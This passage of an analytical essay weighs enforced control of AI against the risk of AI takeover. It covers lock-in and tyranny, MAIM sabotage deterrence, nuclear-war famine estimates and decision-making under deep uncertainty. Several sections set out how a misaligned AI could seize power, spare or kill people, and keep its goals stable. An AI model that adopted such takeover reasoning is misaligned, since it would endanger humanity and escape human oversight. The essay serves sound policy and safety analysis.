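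Finnveden and colleagues think some stability may be necessary to prevent bad values from ever becoming permanent. They suggest an institution that resists every source of change except those that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. But building it might require some of the methods a tyrant would use to preserve a particular ideology. MacAskill has similar aims. Forethought's *Better Futures* lists preventing autocracy after AGI and making explicitly temporary commitments as ways to keep options open. According to Hanson, MacAskill also wants a central power strong enough to pause change for a while and limit competition between values. An authority with that power could also decide which values win, so it would need safeguards like those proposed for a treaty agency.

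### Which outcomes people could undo

People who lose influence over AI haven't necessarily lost it for good. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and will never again have a realistic way to recover it. Being dependent on AI, or losing control of it for a time, isn't enough. The main outcomes differ greatly on this test:

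| Outcome | How it might end | What might make it permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Halt by treaty | Members withdraw, cheat or let it lapse | Somebody captures the agency and secretly builds advanced AI |
| Human tyranny without AGI | The ruler dies, people revolt, values drift or rivals win | A world government might have no rivals, but the other causes remain |
| Human tyranny with loyal AGI | The ruler relents, or the AI systems drift or fail | AI carries out the ruler's goals after the ruler dies |
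| AI rule over living people | The AI shares power, or its values drift in people's favour | Exact copies of the AI keep power, and people cannot resist |
| Extinction | It cannot end for humans | It is permanent from the start |

A halt is the easiest to undo, perhaps too easy, because if one major power withdrew, others could quickly follow. It also delays the technology that could make a tyranny last for millions of years. Officials who captured the agency enforcing the halt might have no rivals, but their human staff would still age and change their minds, so the regime would struggle to keep exactly the same goals for a million years. This protection is incomplete, since Finnveden and colleagues think AI well short of AGI might be enough for extreme stability, and MIRI's draft treaty would leave existing models in use.

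A human ruler with loyal AGI might last as long as an AI ruler, but the human could still choose to end the regime. Over several centuries of extended life, the ruler might get bored, feel remorse or be persuaded by someone. However, a ruler who feared such a change of heart could order the AI to ignore later instructions.

*AGI and Lock-In* doesn't discuss whether an AI that had seized power could keep its own goals stable. Such an AI could copy and check itself much as a human regime's AI systems could. But it would probably have come to power because humans hadn't solved alignment, and it might face the same problem if it wanted to build a more capable successor. It could avoid the problem by never improving itself, or it could risk building a successor with different goals, which might be better or worse for people. If humans had lost influence gradually, there might be no single ruler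 to persuade or replace.

An outcome that people are more likely to undo can still be the worse one. If people have a chance r of eventually recovering a decent future worth 1, and the outcome is worth v if they never do, its expected value is r + (1 − r)v, ignoring the time before recovery. Rule by an easygoing AI, with v = 0.2 and a 5% chance of recovery, would have an expected value of 0.24. A human tyranny with v = −0.2 would need about a 37% chance of recovery to match that. Extinction is worth 0 if nothing valuable comes afterwards, so the same tyranny would be better than extinction if its chance of recovery were above about 17%. A tyranny with v = −1 would need a chance above 50% to be better than extinction.

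## The costs of a war over AI, and who survives it

An attempt to control AI by force could end in a war between nuclear powers long before anyone had built a lasting regime. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that risk because the survivors of a war can rebuild, whereas an AI that killed everyone would leave no survivors. Their argument is strong if an AI takeover means extinction and a war would prevent it, but both assumptions are open to doubt.

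### How rivalry over AI could turn into war

People who want the United States to race for superintelligence usually assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that other governments know this. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that anyone who accepts those assumptions should also expect a serious risk of war. Nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because the victim could still retaliate. If superintelligence could disable that retaliation, a state about to build it would threaten its rivals' survival, and those rivals would have to stop the project before it finished. An all-out nuclear attack would be suicidal, so they would probably try something smaller, such as a cyberattack or a missile strike on data centres and chip factories, and the hope of keeping the war limited would make them more willing to attack.

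Suppose a government values its present security at 1, domination by a rival at 0.2 and nuclear war at 0. If it thinks the rival has a 60% chance of achieving dominance, waiting has an expected value of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.52. A limited strike that was sure to stop the rival's AI project would be worth 1 if the fighting stayed limited and 0 if it became nuclear. The government would therefore prefer to strike if it put the risk of nuclear escalation below 48%. If it thought the rival had only a 10% chance of dominance, waiting would be worth 0.92, and it would strike only if that risk was below 8%.

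Katzke and Futerman see three ways for a state racing to build superintelligence to avoid provoking an attack, each with a problem. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race. It might hide the project, but the huge data centres required are hard to hide. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win, which would require a race so close that nobody had time to spare for safety. Tight security doesn't help much either. Spies may still steal the work and let rivals keep up, and if they can't, rivals have more reason to attack. In one war game of such a race, the states that were behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

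A country that had developed AGI might also attack others to keep its advantage. The political scientist Karl Mueller makes this point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). A coalition enforcing a ban would have to be ready to attack as well, as MIRI's draft treaty allows. And if the United States and China fought over Taiwan for reasons other than AI, either might bomb the other's AI industry.

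James Fearon, another contributor to the collection, doubts that AI could remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy or disable nearly all its submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at once, in an operation that nobody could test beforehand. No computer could predict the routes of these forces if generals chose them by tossing a coin in private. Even a country with a perfect missile shield would have to worry about bombs smuggled into its cities by its enemy. Fearon concludes that a state with AGI couldn't safely conquer a nuclear-armed one, or even coerce it much on matters it considered vital.

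If he is right, a government that is falling behind has much less reason to strike. But even a coalition with the world's best AI would find it very hard to force a nuclear-armed holdout to stop, so his argument makes enforced control look less dangerous mainly because it makes such control look less feasible. The argument offers little reassurance about AI takeover, on which he says he has no considered view. Nuclear deterrence works by threatening cities whose people the other side wants to keep alive, and a misaligned AI may have nothing equivalent to lose.

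Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. In the example above, the government's willingness to strike depended entirely on its estimate of the rival's chances. Fearon still thinks a premeditated first strike is unlikely. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states could turn this fear into a system of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Each major power would threaten to sabotage any rival project that seemed likely to give its owner dominance or to escape control. Sabotage could start with covert interference in training runs and escalate to physical attacks on data centres. Knowing this, nobody would make a serious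 bid for superintelligence.

The name resembles mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM states threaten to attack first, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They think frontier projects are easy targets at present, because data centres are too big and hot to bury easily, most laboratories have lax security, and chip supply chains are fragile. Their clearest red line is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement.

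Most of the criticism concerns whether the threat is credible and when a state would carry it out. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the proposal for the research organisation RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and Mazarr later restated their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold for when to attack. Each side would watch the other with near paranoia, in what they called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

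The threat of sabotage may also fail to deter. A government that gives up its project loses about as much as it would if the project were sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope that it isn't. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a government determined to race would still have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, and that this would reveal its intentions before the work was finished. Deterrence also depends on rivals having time to react. David Abecassis of MIRI has argued that recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections are for months to years.

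MAIM's proponents also argue that red lines don't have to be exact. American generals have hinted that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out exactly how destructive it would have to be. This is a fair answer to the demand for precision, but it doesn't solve the problem of seeing what a rival is doing. A power grid failure is obvious, but people outside a laboratory may not notice when its AI systems stop needing human researchers. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies the ability to detect and stop dangerous progress in time as one of the key assumptions behind such schemes.

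Hendrycks and Khoja's best reply is that most of these dangers come from the race itself. Governments will consider sabotage whether or not anyone writes a theory about it, so it's better for them to agree on steps short of war and tell each other what would provoke an attack. If so, MAIM should be compared with a race in which states make the same threats less clearly, rather than with peace.

Mazarr doesn't accept that comparison, because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no moment at which one country could subjugate the rest. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to disperse, defend and duplicate their data centres so that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend resilience over trying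 to win the race or slow it down. This advice conflicts with MAIM, under which states should avoid hardening their projects so much that rivals see it as an escalation.

Hardening data centres would make a surprise attack less attractive, but it would also weaken any attempt to restrain AI by force. If they became very resistant to hackers and saboteurs, missiles would be the only way left to attack them, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls dangerously unstable. The same paper is fairly sympathetic to deterrence but expects it to slow AI development rather than stop it permanently. A state that relies on sabotage would therefore repeatedly risk war to gain a series of delays.

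### How many people a nuclear war would kill

A strike on some data centres might kill only a few hundred people. The survivors' argument has to cope with the possibility that it leads to something much larger. Most of the deaths in a large nuclear war would probably come from hunger, because burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests far from the fighting. Lili Xia and colleagues modelled this in *Global food insecurity and famine* (2022):

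| Modelled war | Soot, in millions of tonnes | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 250 small weapons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| India and Pakistan, 500 larger weapons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies and Russia, 4,400 weapons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

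Xia and her colleagues assumed that international trade in food would stop and that farmers wouldn't switch to hardier crops. People would presumably try to adapt, for example by growing seaweed or building greenhouses, and could save a great many lives if governments still functioned. But a collapse of fertiliser supplies, power and public order could also make the famine worse than a model of sunlight and crops predicts.

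The amount of soot is more controversial. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot stayed too low to cause a long global winter. Alan Robock, one of Xia's co-authors, and others replied that Reisner's team had modelled an area with too little fuel for a firestorm that would lift soot high. Both sides are extrapolating from very few real cases, mainly the cities burned in the Second World War. If the lower soot estimates are right, most of the predicted famine deaths would not happen, but a full-scale war could still kill hundreds of millions of people.

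Even in the worst row of the table, about 2.5 billion of today's people survive, roughly the world's population in 1950. In a 2020 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Luisa Rodriguez judged it fairly unlikely that a collapse of civilisation would lead directly to extinction, even if it killed the great majority of people. Survivors would have libraries, tools and a lot of scrap metal, but less coal and oil that is easy to extract than the people who first industrialised. They might also rebuild industry without rebuilding tolerable governments. No industrial civilisation has ever collapsed worldwide, so any estimate of the chance of a full recovery is mostly judgement.

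### How many people an AI takeover would kill

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a takeover to leave no survivors, which Greenblatt finds implausible. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill about half of all living people in expectation and have about a 25% chance of causing extinction. He calls these notes low-effort and very speculative.

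An AI with effectively all the power and no reason to keep people alive would probably kill everyone as a side effect of industrial growth, for instance by boiling the oceans with waste heat. But an AI that cared about people even slightly might spare them, because keeping them alive might delay its expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Greenblatt thinks such slight concern is about 85% likely. It might come from the AI's training, or from an expectation of trading with others, such as aliens, who wanted humans to survive. He thinks there is about a 20% chance that slight concern would not be enough, perhaps because the AI was impatient or because several AI systems were locked in a race. Together these estimates give about a 70% chance that slight concern exists and is sufficient, and the possibility of stronger concern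 raises the odds of survival a little further.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | A 25% chance that most people die, which includes the 15% |
| An AI that wants people dead or drastically altered | 4% | An 8% chance of many deaths, presumably including the 4% |
| The seizure of power itself, if industrial growth doesn't cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die in expectation |

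Adding these up, with some allowance for overlap, gives roughly a 25% chance of extinction. If humanity survives, about 35% of people die on average. Across both outcomes, expected deaths are around half the population.

One reader of the notes accepted the structure of the argument but put the chance that an AI would care "even a little bit" at no more than 10–15%. The reader thought developers skilled enough to give an AI real concern for people would probably have prevented the takeover. An AI with a distorted version of that concern might prefer to simulate crude humans that praise it all day. By contrast, a commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thought a takeover was reasonably likely to cause billions of deaths, but put the chance nearer 50% than 99%.

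Greenblatt also expects a *weaker* AI to kill more people during a takeover, because it would find it harder to ensure victory without mass killing. So if sabotage and sanctions kept AI systems from becoming overwhelmingly powerful but didn't stop one from rebelling, the rebellion might be deadlier, though it would also be more likely to fail.

### What the survivors are worth

In Xia's worst case, a full-scale nuclear war would kill about 70% of the people now alive, more than the 50% that Greenblatt expects a takeover to kill. For someone who cares only about present people, such a war is therefore worse than a takeover. On that view, suppose an enforcement policy would eliminate a 10% risk of takeover. It would save 5% of the population in expectation, so it would be worthwhile only if it raised the risk of full-scale war by less than about 7 percentage points.

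The survivors' argument is much stronger if all future people count. Suppose a decent human-run future is worth 1 and a future under AI rule is worth 0.2, the middle of the range Greenblatt gave in his exchange with Barnett. Suppose also that survivors have a 90% chance of recovering fully from the war, and then face the same 10% risk of takeover as before. With no enforcement, the expected value of the future is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.92. After a war, it is 0.9 × 0.92, or about 0.83. If enforcement without a war leads to a future worth 1, the policy is worthwhile as long as the risk of war is below about 47%.

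| Who counts | Greatest acceptable risk of full-scale war, to remove a 10% risk of takeover |
|---|---|
| People alive now | About 7% |
| Everyone who might ever live | About 47% |

These thresholds depend on invented figures, but they differ because of how the second calculation weighs five billion deaths, not because of any disagreement about AI. It gives those deaths almost no weight compared with everything that might happen over millions of years. Many people will see that as a reason to distrust the calculation, and anyone who accepts it should at least be quite sure of its other assumptions.

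The most doubtful assumption is that enforcement without a war leads to a future worth 1. If the enforcers made the future just 8% worse, that would cancel the whole gain from preventing takeover, even without a war. The 90% chance of recovery also matters, because it means the world after a war would be worth at most 0.9, even if nobody ever built dangerous AI again. With these figures, a war that was sure to happen could not be worth fighting to prevent a 10% risk of takeover. Someone who thinks takeover is 90% likely and would kill everyone could reach the opposite conclusion.

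### What winning does to the winners

The side that wins a war over AI will be the one with more weapons, more industry or a greater willingness to take losses. None of these has much to do with governing well or making AI safe. A nuclear war might leave none of the fighting states able to run the world, so people who expect the free world to win and then rebuild at leisure are assuming a fairly small war. In Xia's model, Australia and New Zealand are among the few countries that could still feed themselves after the largest war, and her team expected them to face an influx of refugees.

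Governments at war ration food, censor news and detain people they consider dangerous, usually with a good deal of public support. After a war over AI, the victors would have another reason to keep these powers, because they would have to find the defeated side's hidden chips and researchers. They could truthfully say that the last failure to do so had killed millions. If they also had loyal AGI, their rule could become very hard to end.

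Katzke and Futerman think that winning the AI race would endanger a democracy even without a war, because a system able to defeat every foreign army would also help the few people who controlled it stage a coup. A fast, secret project leaves little time to design safeguards against this or to ask the public what it wants. The usual argument for an American victory is that it would protect liberal democracy from authoritarian rule, and a victory that ended democracy at home would fail to do that.

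The survivors might well start another AI race. The United States and the Soviet Union won the Second World War as allies, and by 1949 both had tested nuclear weapons. However, terrible wars also make people willing to accept rules they would otherwise refuse, and the two countries later worked together to stop other states from getting the bomb. A war that destroyed the world's few advanced chip factories could also delay AI for a long time. That might be long enough to make AI safe if people kept working on alignment, but the research would need funding even during a famine.

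War would probably make misaligned AI more likely while it lasted. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, argues in Kreps and colleagues' collection that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety. A government that expected to lose a war would have a much stronger reason to do so, and might hand its weapons to an AI system it hadn't finished testing. A limited strike on some of its data centres could also push a government to cut corners, by convincing it that it had to beat its rivals to powerful AI.

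Katzke and Futerman add that a lead is likely to be decisive only if AI improves very fast, which is also when control is hardest. Methods for controlling one generation of AI might stop working on the next, and developers would have almost no time to find new ones.

### The same questions for an agreement

An agreement that governments accept willingly has no victor and creates fewer emergency powers, because nobody needs to occupy a defeated country to enforce it. The usual objection is that states can't safely trust each other. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control of superintelligence if it develops it, and a 20% chance that China will develop it if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally disastrous. A government that cares only about national survival will then go ahead, even though it believes it is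 risking human extinction.

The two researchers argue that this changes if each side can see that the other is holding back. They describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing whatever the other does. These are their illustrative payoffs to one state:

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
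|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| This state races | 2 | 1 |

If the chance that the other state holds back is p, restraint is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p. Restraint is better when p is above 1/9, or about 11%, so verification could be very imperfect and still make restraint the better choice. Katzke and Futerman even think that enforcement would rarely be necessary, since a state that understood the danger would not want to cheat.

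This depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone, which is low because they expect a lone racer to face war, loss of control or the end of its own political system. A leader who thinks these dangers are exaggerated might put it at 9, and would then hold back only if p was above 50%. If the payoff is above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and verification won't make restraint attractive unless cheating also brings punishment. The leader whom Yudkowsky and Soares imagine, who sees a 95% chance of great wealth and power, is playing that game. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* says that pride or fear of seeming unpatriotic may also stop leaders from giving up national autonomy, even when coordination requires it.

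Whether anyone could verify an agreement is also in dispute. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to Kreps and colleagues' collection, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses look alike and are spread throughout the economy. Inspectors who saw enough to detect cheating would also see military and commercial secrets. An analysis from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, similarly objects to treating AI as a weapon that inspectors can count. It adds that China is behind in several critical areas and would gain if everyone else slowed down.

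Katzke and Futerman use Vaynman and Volpe's theory to reach a more hopeful conclusion about superintelligence. They argue that most AI is used throughout the economy, but a superintelligence project would need the largest data centres and wouldn't yet be part of the economy, so inspectors could watch for it without examining everything else. They concede that this could change if developers learned to train such systems with far less computing power or across scattered sites.

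The harm from a failed agreement depends on how it fails. If one country withdraws openly, the race resumes, and everybody has lost some time and some of the benefits of AI. Secret cheating is worse. In the table above, the honest state scores only 1 point lower than it would by racing, but the real loss could be much larger, because that state might discover its rival's nearly finished project and have only weeks to decide whether to attack. Early warning matters as much to an agreement as it does to MAIM, and the hotline and incident channel that the United States and China have discussed would help with both.

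An agreement may also need some threat of force behind it. Hendrycks and Khoja think that wary rivals would never accept a halt without a way to stop violations, and that deterrence could develop into a system of inspection. Brundage includes military action among the possible penalties, but distinguishes it from a preventive strike because it would respond to a breach of published rules. A government that knows which rule would provoke an attack can avoid breaking it, but if its rivals would strike because they fear its success, it can reassure them only by failing. The distinction is weaker for a state that never accepted the rules, because enforcement would look to it much like the preventive war that the agreement was supposed to avoid. If that state had nuclear weapons, it could respond as it would to such a war.

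## Choosing when the probabilities and values are unknown

A government considering force to control AI needs to know how likely an AI takeover is, how likely the enforcers are to become tyrants, and how good or bad each outcome would be. People disagree widely about these questions and can't justify precise answers, a situation decision theorists call deep uncertainty. People can still work out how large one of these probabilities or values would have to be to change the decision, which is often easier than estimating it.

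### How likely tyranny has to be

Start with outcomes, leaving aside how anyone would bring them about. Let a decent human-run future be worth 1, a future under AI rule A, and a lasting human tyranny T. If t is the chance that control turns into tyranny, control has an expected value of (1 − t) + tT. Control is therefore worse in expectation than AI rule when

t > (1 − A)/(1 − T).

The top of the fraction is the loss from having an AI ruler instead of a decent human government, and the bottom is the loss if that government becomes a tyranny. The table gives the chance of tyranny above which keeping control is worse than losing it. The row for A = 0.2 uses the middle of Greenblatt's range.

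| Value of AI rule | T = 0 | T = −1 | T = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| A = 0.2 | 80% | 40% | 7% |
| A = 0 | Never | 50% | 9% |
| A = −1 | Never | Never | 18% |

Someone who thinks tyranny merely wastes the future can prefer control even if they are very pessimistic about governments, but someone who thinks it could be ten times as bad as a decent future is good would have to be less pessimistic. Caplan estimates a 25% chance of lasting totalitarianism if the world comes under one government. At that probability, and with A at 0.2, control under such a government is better than AI rule as long as T is above −2.2.

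T depends partly on how heavily suffering counts. A footnote in Forethought's *Better Futures* cites draft work in which MacAskill estimates that bads such as suffering deserve about 4 to 10 times the weight of goods such as happiness. Suppose a tyranny contained as much misery as a decent future contains happiness, and nothing else that mattered. T would then be between −4 and −10, and the threshold between 16% and 7%. MacAskill expects people to create bads less often than they miss chances to produce goods. He suspects that improving good futures is generally a higher priority than preventing mass suffering, but is far from certain.

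### From outcomes to policies

A government can choose only whether to enforce limits on AI, which changes the odds of each outcome. Let q be the chance of losing control if nobody enforces limits. With A at 0.2, not enforcing them is worth (1 − q) + 0.2q, or 1 − 0.8q. If enforcement always prevents loss of control and T is 0, enforcement is worth 1 − t, so it is worse than not enforcing when t is above 0.8q. That threshold is 20% if q is 25%, and 72% if q is 90%.

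If enforcing also has a 30% chance of causing a war that leaves nothing of value, enforcement is worth 0.7 × (1 − t). If q is 25%, refraining is worth 0.8, so enforcement is worse even if tyranny is impossible. If q is 90%, refraining is worth 0.28, and enforcement is worse only when t is above 60%.

These calculations leave a lot out. Enforcement might fail to stop a takeover, and tyranny could also arise without it, for example through an AI-enabled coup. The survivors of a war might recover as well. Changing one assumption at a time gives these thresholds:

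| Assumption | Enforcement is worse if t is above (q = 25%) | Enforcement is worse if t is above (q = 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement always works and causes no war | 20% | 72% |
| Enforcement only halves the chance of losing control | 11% | 65% |
| Without enforcement, humans who keep control have a 10% chance of tyranny anyway | 27.5% | 73% |
| Enforcement has a 30% chance of causing a war that leaves nothing | 0% | 60% |
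| The same chance of war, but survivors have a 90% chance of recovering and then face the original risk of takeover | 17% | 71% |

The size of q and whether a war's damage would be permanent both matter more than most of these changes. A war that people would probably recover from barely affects the threshold, again because the calculation gives the deaths very little weight.

Another simplification, which is harder to fix, is that the calculation treats t and q as separate when the same facts could raise both. If takeover is likely because a few chips are enough to build a dangerous system, enforcers would have to watch almost everyone, which would make tyranny more likely too. Someone who puts q at 90% therefore shouldn't simply borrow a low t from someone who imagines inspectors visiting a few large data centres.

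### Multiplying survival by flourishing

MacAskill and Philip Trammell use a simpler model in Forethought's *Supplement* (2025). They write S for the chance of getting through this century without anything that locks in a future of almost no value, and F for the expected value of the future if we do get through. The overall expected value of the future is then roughly S × F. On their scale, 1 is the best feasible future, defined as the 99.99th percentile of what they think could happen, so a decent future may score far below 1. "Almost no value" means within 0.1 percentage points of zero.

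With their illustrative figures, S is 80% and F is 10%, so the future is worth 0.08. Raising S by one percentage point adds 0.001, and raising F by one point adds 0.008. In general, a point of F is worth more than a point of S whenever S is larger than F. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* concedes that the argument doesn't work for readers who think doom very likely. If S were only 5% and F were still 10%, a point of S would be worth twice as much as a point of F.

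Under the model, enforced control that raised S from 80% to 95% would be worthwhile as long as F stayed above about 8.4%. It could therefore reduce the value of surviving futures by up to 16% and still be worthwhile. That is a larger loss than many people might expect, but much smaller than the loss from a lasting tyranny.

MacAskill and Trammell also give a numerical example of Trammell's older point that worlds that need rescuing may be worse than average. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. On average, F is 10% and the risk is 20%. If somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, and the expected value of its future falls to 1.9%. Preventing the catastrophe is therefore worth about a fifth of what it would be if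 F were 10%.

MacAskill and Trammell give a possible reason for the opposite effect. If much better algorithms are possible, AI may become dangerous sooner, but a surviving civilisation could also get more value from each unit of computation. Worlds with a high risk of takeover might then have better futures than average. They find the first argument stronger but call the matter debatable.

They assume that F is positive. If it were negative, raising the chance of survival would make things worse. F can be positive even when some surviving futures are terrible. Suppose that nine in ten surviving futures are worth 0.3 and the tenth is a tyranny worth −1.7. F is then 0.1, the same as if every surviving future were worth 0.1. But only in the first case could a policy triple F by replacing the tyranny with another future worth 0.3.

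S also differs from the chance that humans keep control. A cruel dictatorship worth −0.5 counts as survival because its value is far from zero. An AI takeover might count too. If human-run futures are worth 10% of the best feasible one and AI rule is worth a fifth of that, AI rule is worth 2%, well outside the 0.1-point margin.

MacAskill and Trammell notice a version of this problem when they consider aliens. A worthless AI that crowded out a good alien civilisation would have a very negative effect, not a zero one. Under the strict definition, this takeover would count as survival. They respond by moving the zero point, so that a future run by unfeeling AI systems with worthless goals scores 0. That works for their purposes, but comparing several kinds of takeover with several kinds of human rule requires separate values for A and T.

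### Planning for the worst case

Some decision rules don't need probabilities. Under maximin, people choose the option with the best worst case. Under minimax regret, they work out each option's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best available option in each situation, and choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

In this example, a government must choose without knowing whether an AI would seize power or whether its own enforcers would become tyrants. AI rule is worth 0.2 and tyranny is worth 0. The table leaves out the case where neither danger is real, because both options are then worth 1.

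| | AI would seize power; enforcers stay decent | AI would seize power; enforcers become tyrants | AI would not seize power; enforcers become tyrants | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforce | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Refrain | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Refraining wins under both rules. But suppose the government expects AI rule to be full of suffering and rates it at −1. The worst case for refraining is now −1 and its largest regret is 2, so enforcing wins under both rules. In this table, both rules favour enforcement exactly when tyranny is worth more than AI rule, so anyone using them still has to judge which is worse.

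Another problem with maximin is that it ignores how unlikely the worst case is. A one-in-a-million chance of tyranny would rule out enforcement in the first version of the table, even if takeover were nearly certain. If near misses in alignment could produce an AI ruler worth −100, and the worst imaginable human tyrant would score only −50, maximin would favour enforcement solely because the worst outcome anyone had described for it was less bad.

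The two rules can lead to different choices when a compromise is available. Suppose limited controls, which inspectors apply only to the largest data centres, are worth 0.6 in the first column of the original table, 0.1 in the second and 0.6 in the third. Their largest regret is 0.4, so they are the best option under minimax regret. But their worst case is 0.1, so refraining is still best under maximin. Compromises like this often do well under minimax regret because they avoid large mistakes in either direction. Here, the result depends on the limited controls working. If they failed to stop the AI, they would be worth only 0.2 in the first column, and their largest regret would be 0.8, no better than refraining.

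### Doubts about weighing the future at all

All of these methods assume that people can say something useful about which futures an action makes more likely. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Greaves examined when that assumption fails, starting with trivial acts. Someone who helps an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which can affect which children they later conceive, and so who will be alive in a century. These effects don't fade with time, and they are unlikely to cancel out, because the sum of random steps up and down tends to move further from zero as more steps are added.

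Greaves thinks this kind of ignorance is harmless. For any story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which *not* helping her does, so the unforeseeable effects make no difference to the *expected* value of helping. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) disputes Greaves's distinction between these cases and harder ones, and concludes that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

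Greaves uses the term "complex cluelessness" for cases where people have real reasons to expect better long-run effects from one act, other reasons to expect better effects from the alternative, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that distributes bednets to protect children from malaria. Saving children's lives also affects the size of the population, and there are reasonable arguments that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Enforced control of AI poses the same problem. It might prevent an AI takeover, or it might create the means for a permanent tyranny, and the arguments for these two possibilities rest on very different kinds of evidence.

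One response is to choose a best guess for each probability and calculate anyway. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, calls this "run the numbers". Greaves accepts that this may be correct, but she also explores the idea that when the evidence doesn't favour one set of probabilities over others, a rational person should keep all of them under consideration.

In *Maximal cluelessness*, Andreas Mogensen (2019) considers what such a person should do. Under the maximality rule, they prefer one act to another only if it has the higher expected value on every set of probabilities they find reasonable. Suppose a government thinks q could be anywhere from 25% to 90% and t anywhere from 5% to 40%. Without a risk of war, enforcement is worth between 0.6 and 0.95, and refraining between 0.28 and 0.8. Enforcement is far better with the highest q and the lowest t, but worse with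 the lowest q and the highest t. The government therefore has no preference under the rule, and either choice is permissible.

Under this rule, the government would prefer enforcement only if its highest reasonable t were below 0.8 times its lowest reasonable q, assuming the two can vary independently. Someone close to MIRI's view might put q between 80% and 95% and t at no more than 60%, which just satisfies that condition. People with strong enough views can therefore still reach a decision under Mogensen's rule, but they have to defend their whole range of estimates, and a single reasonable-looking estimate outside it could undo their conclusion.

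Anthony DiGiovanni (2026) raises a broader objection in *Cluelessness*, an essay that shares its title with Greaves's paper. People haven't thought of many of the possible consequences, and they understand the rest only in outline. "Misaligned AI takes over" covers an enormous variety of futures, and nobody can list them all. DiGiovanni also points to a history of discoveries that made apparently good actions look bad. One such discovery was the risk of near misses in alignment research.

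DiGiovanni argues that to prefer an act on impartial grounds, we need some reason to expect that it would have the higher expected value if we could weigh all its consequences. We have no such reason when our understanding is too coarse, and our understanding of how our actions affect everyone, everywhere, is always too coarse. DiGiovanni concludes that nobody is justified in preferring one act to another because of its total effects. On this view, a government has no impartial reason either to enforce control or to refrain.

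DiGiovanni claims only that concern for everyone's good can't guide the choice, not that nothing matters. People can still have reasons to be honest or compassionate.

### Replies to the sceptics

The unknown consequences may cancel out, as they do with the old lady. MacAskill and Soares have both suggested something like this. DiGiovanni answers that each new discovery should change what we expect of the consequences we haven't found yet, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the two sides stayed exactly balanced. This seems right, but it shows only that the balance is inexact, not that the imbalance is large enough to outweigh a known danger.

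Others argue that rough judgement only has to be slightly better than chance to be useful. Forecasters predict some events a few years ahead with modest success, and a person with no better information might as well use whatever skill they have. DiGiovanni replies that success with near-term events is weak evidence that we can predict the whole future. Biases may also determine which considerations occur to us, since people are more likely to think of the interesting ones.

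A related objection is that people also make everyday choices without being aware of many of the consequences. DiGiovanni accepts this but thinks such unawareness becomes a problem past some threshold. In everyday matters, people understand how things work and have often succeeded before, so the details they leave out rarely change the answer. With superintelligence and space settlement, they have neither advantage. Enforced control probably falls on both sides of the threshold, because history offers a good deal of evidence about how inspectorates behave and how wars begin, but almost none about what an AI ruler would do over a million years.

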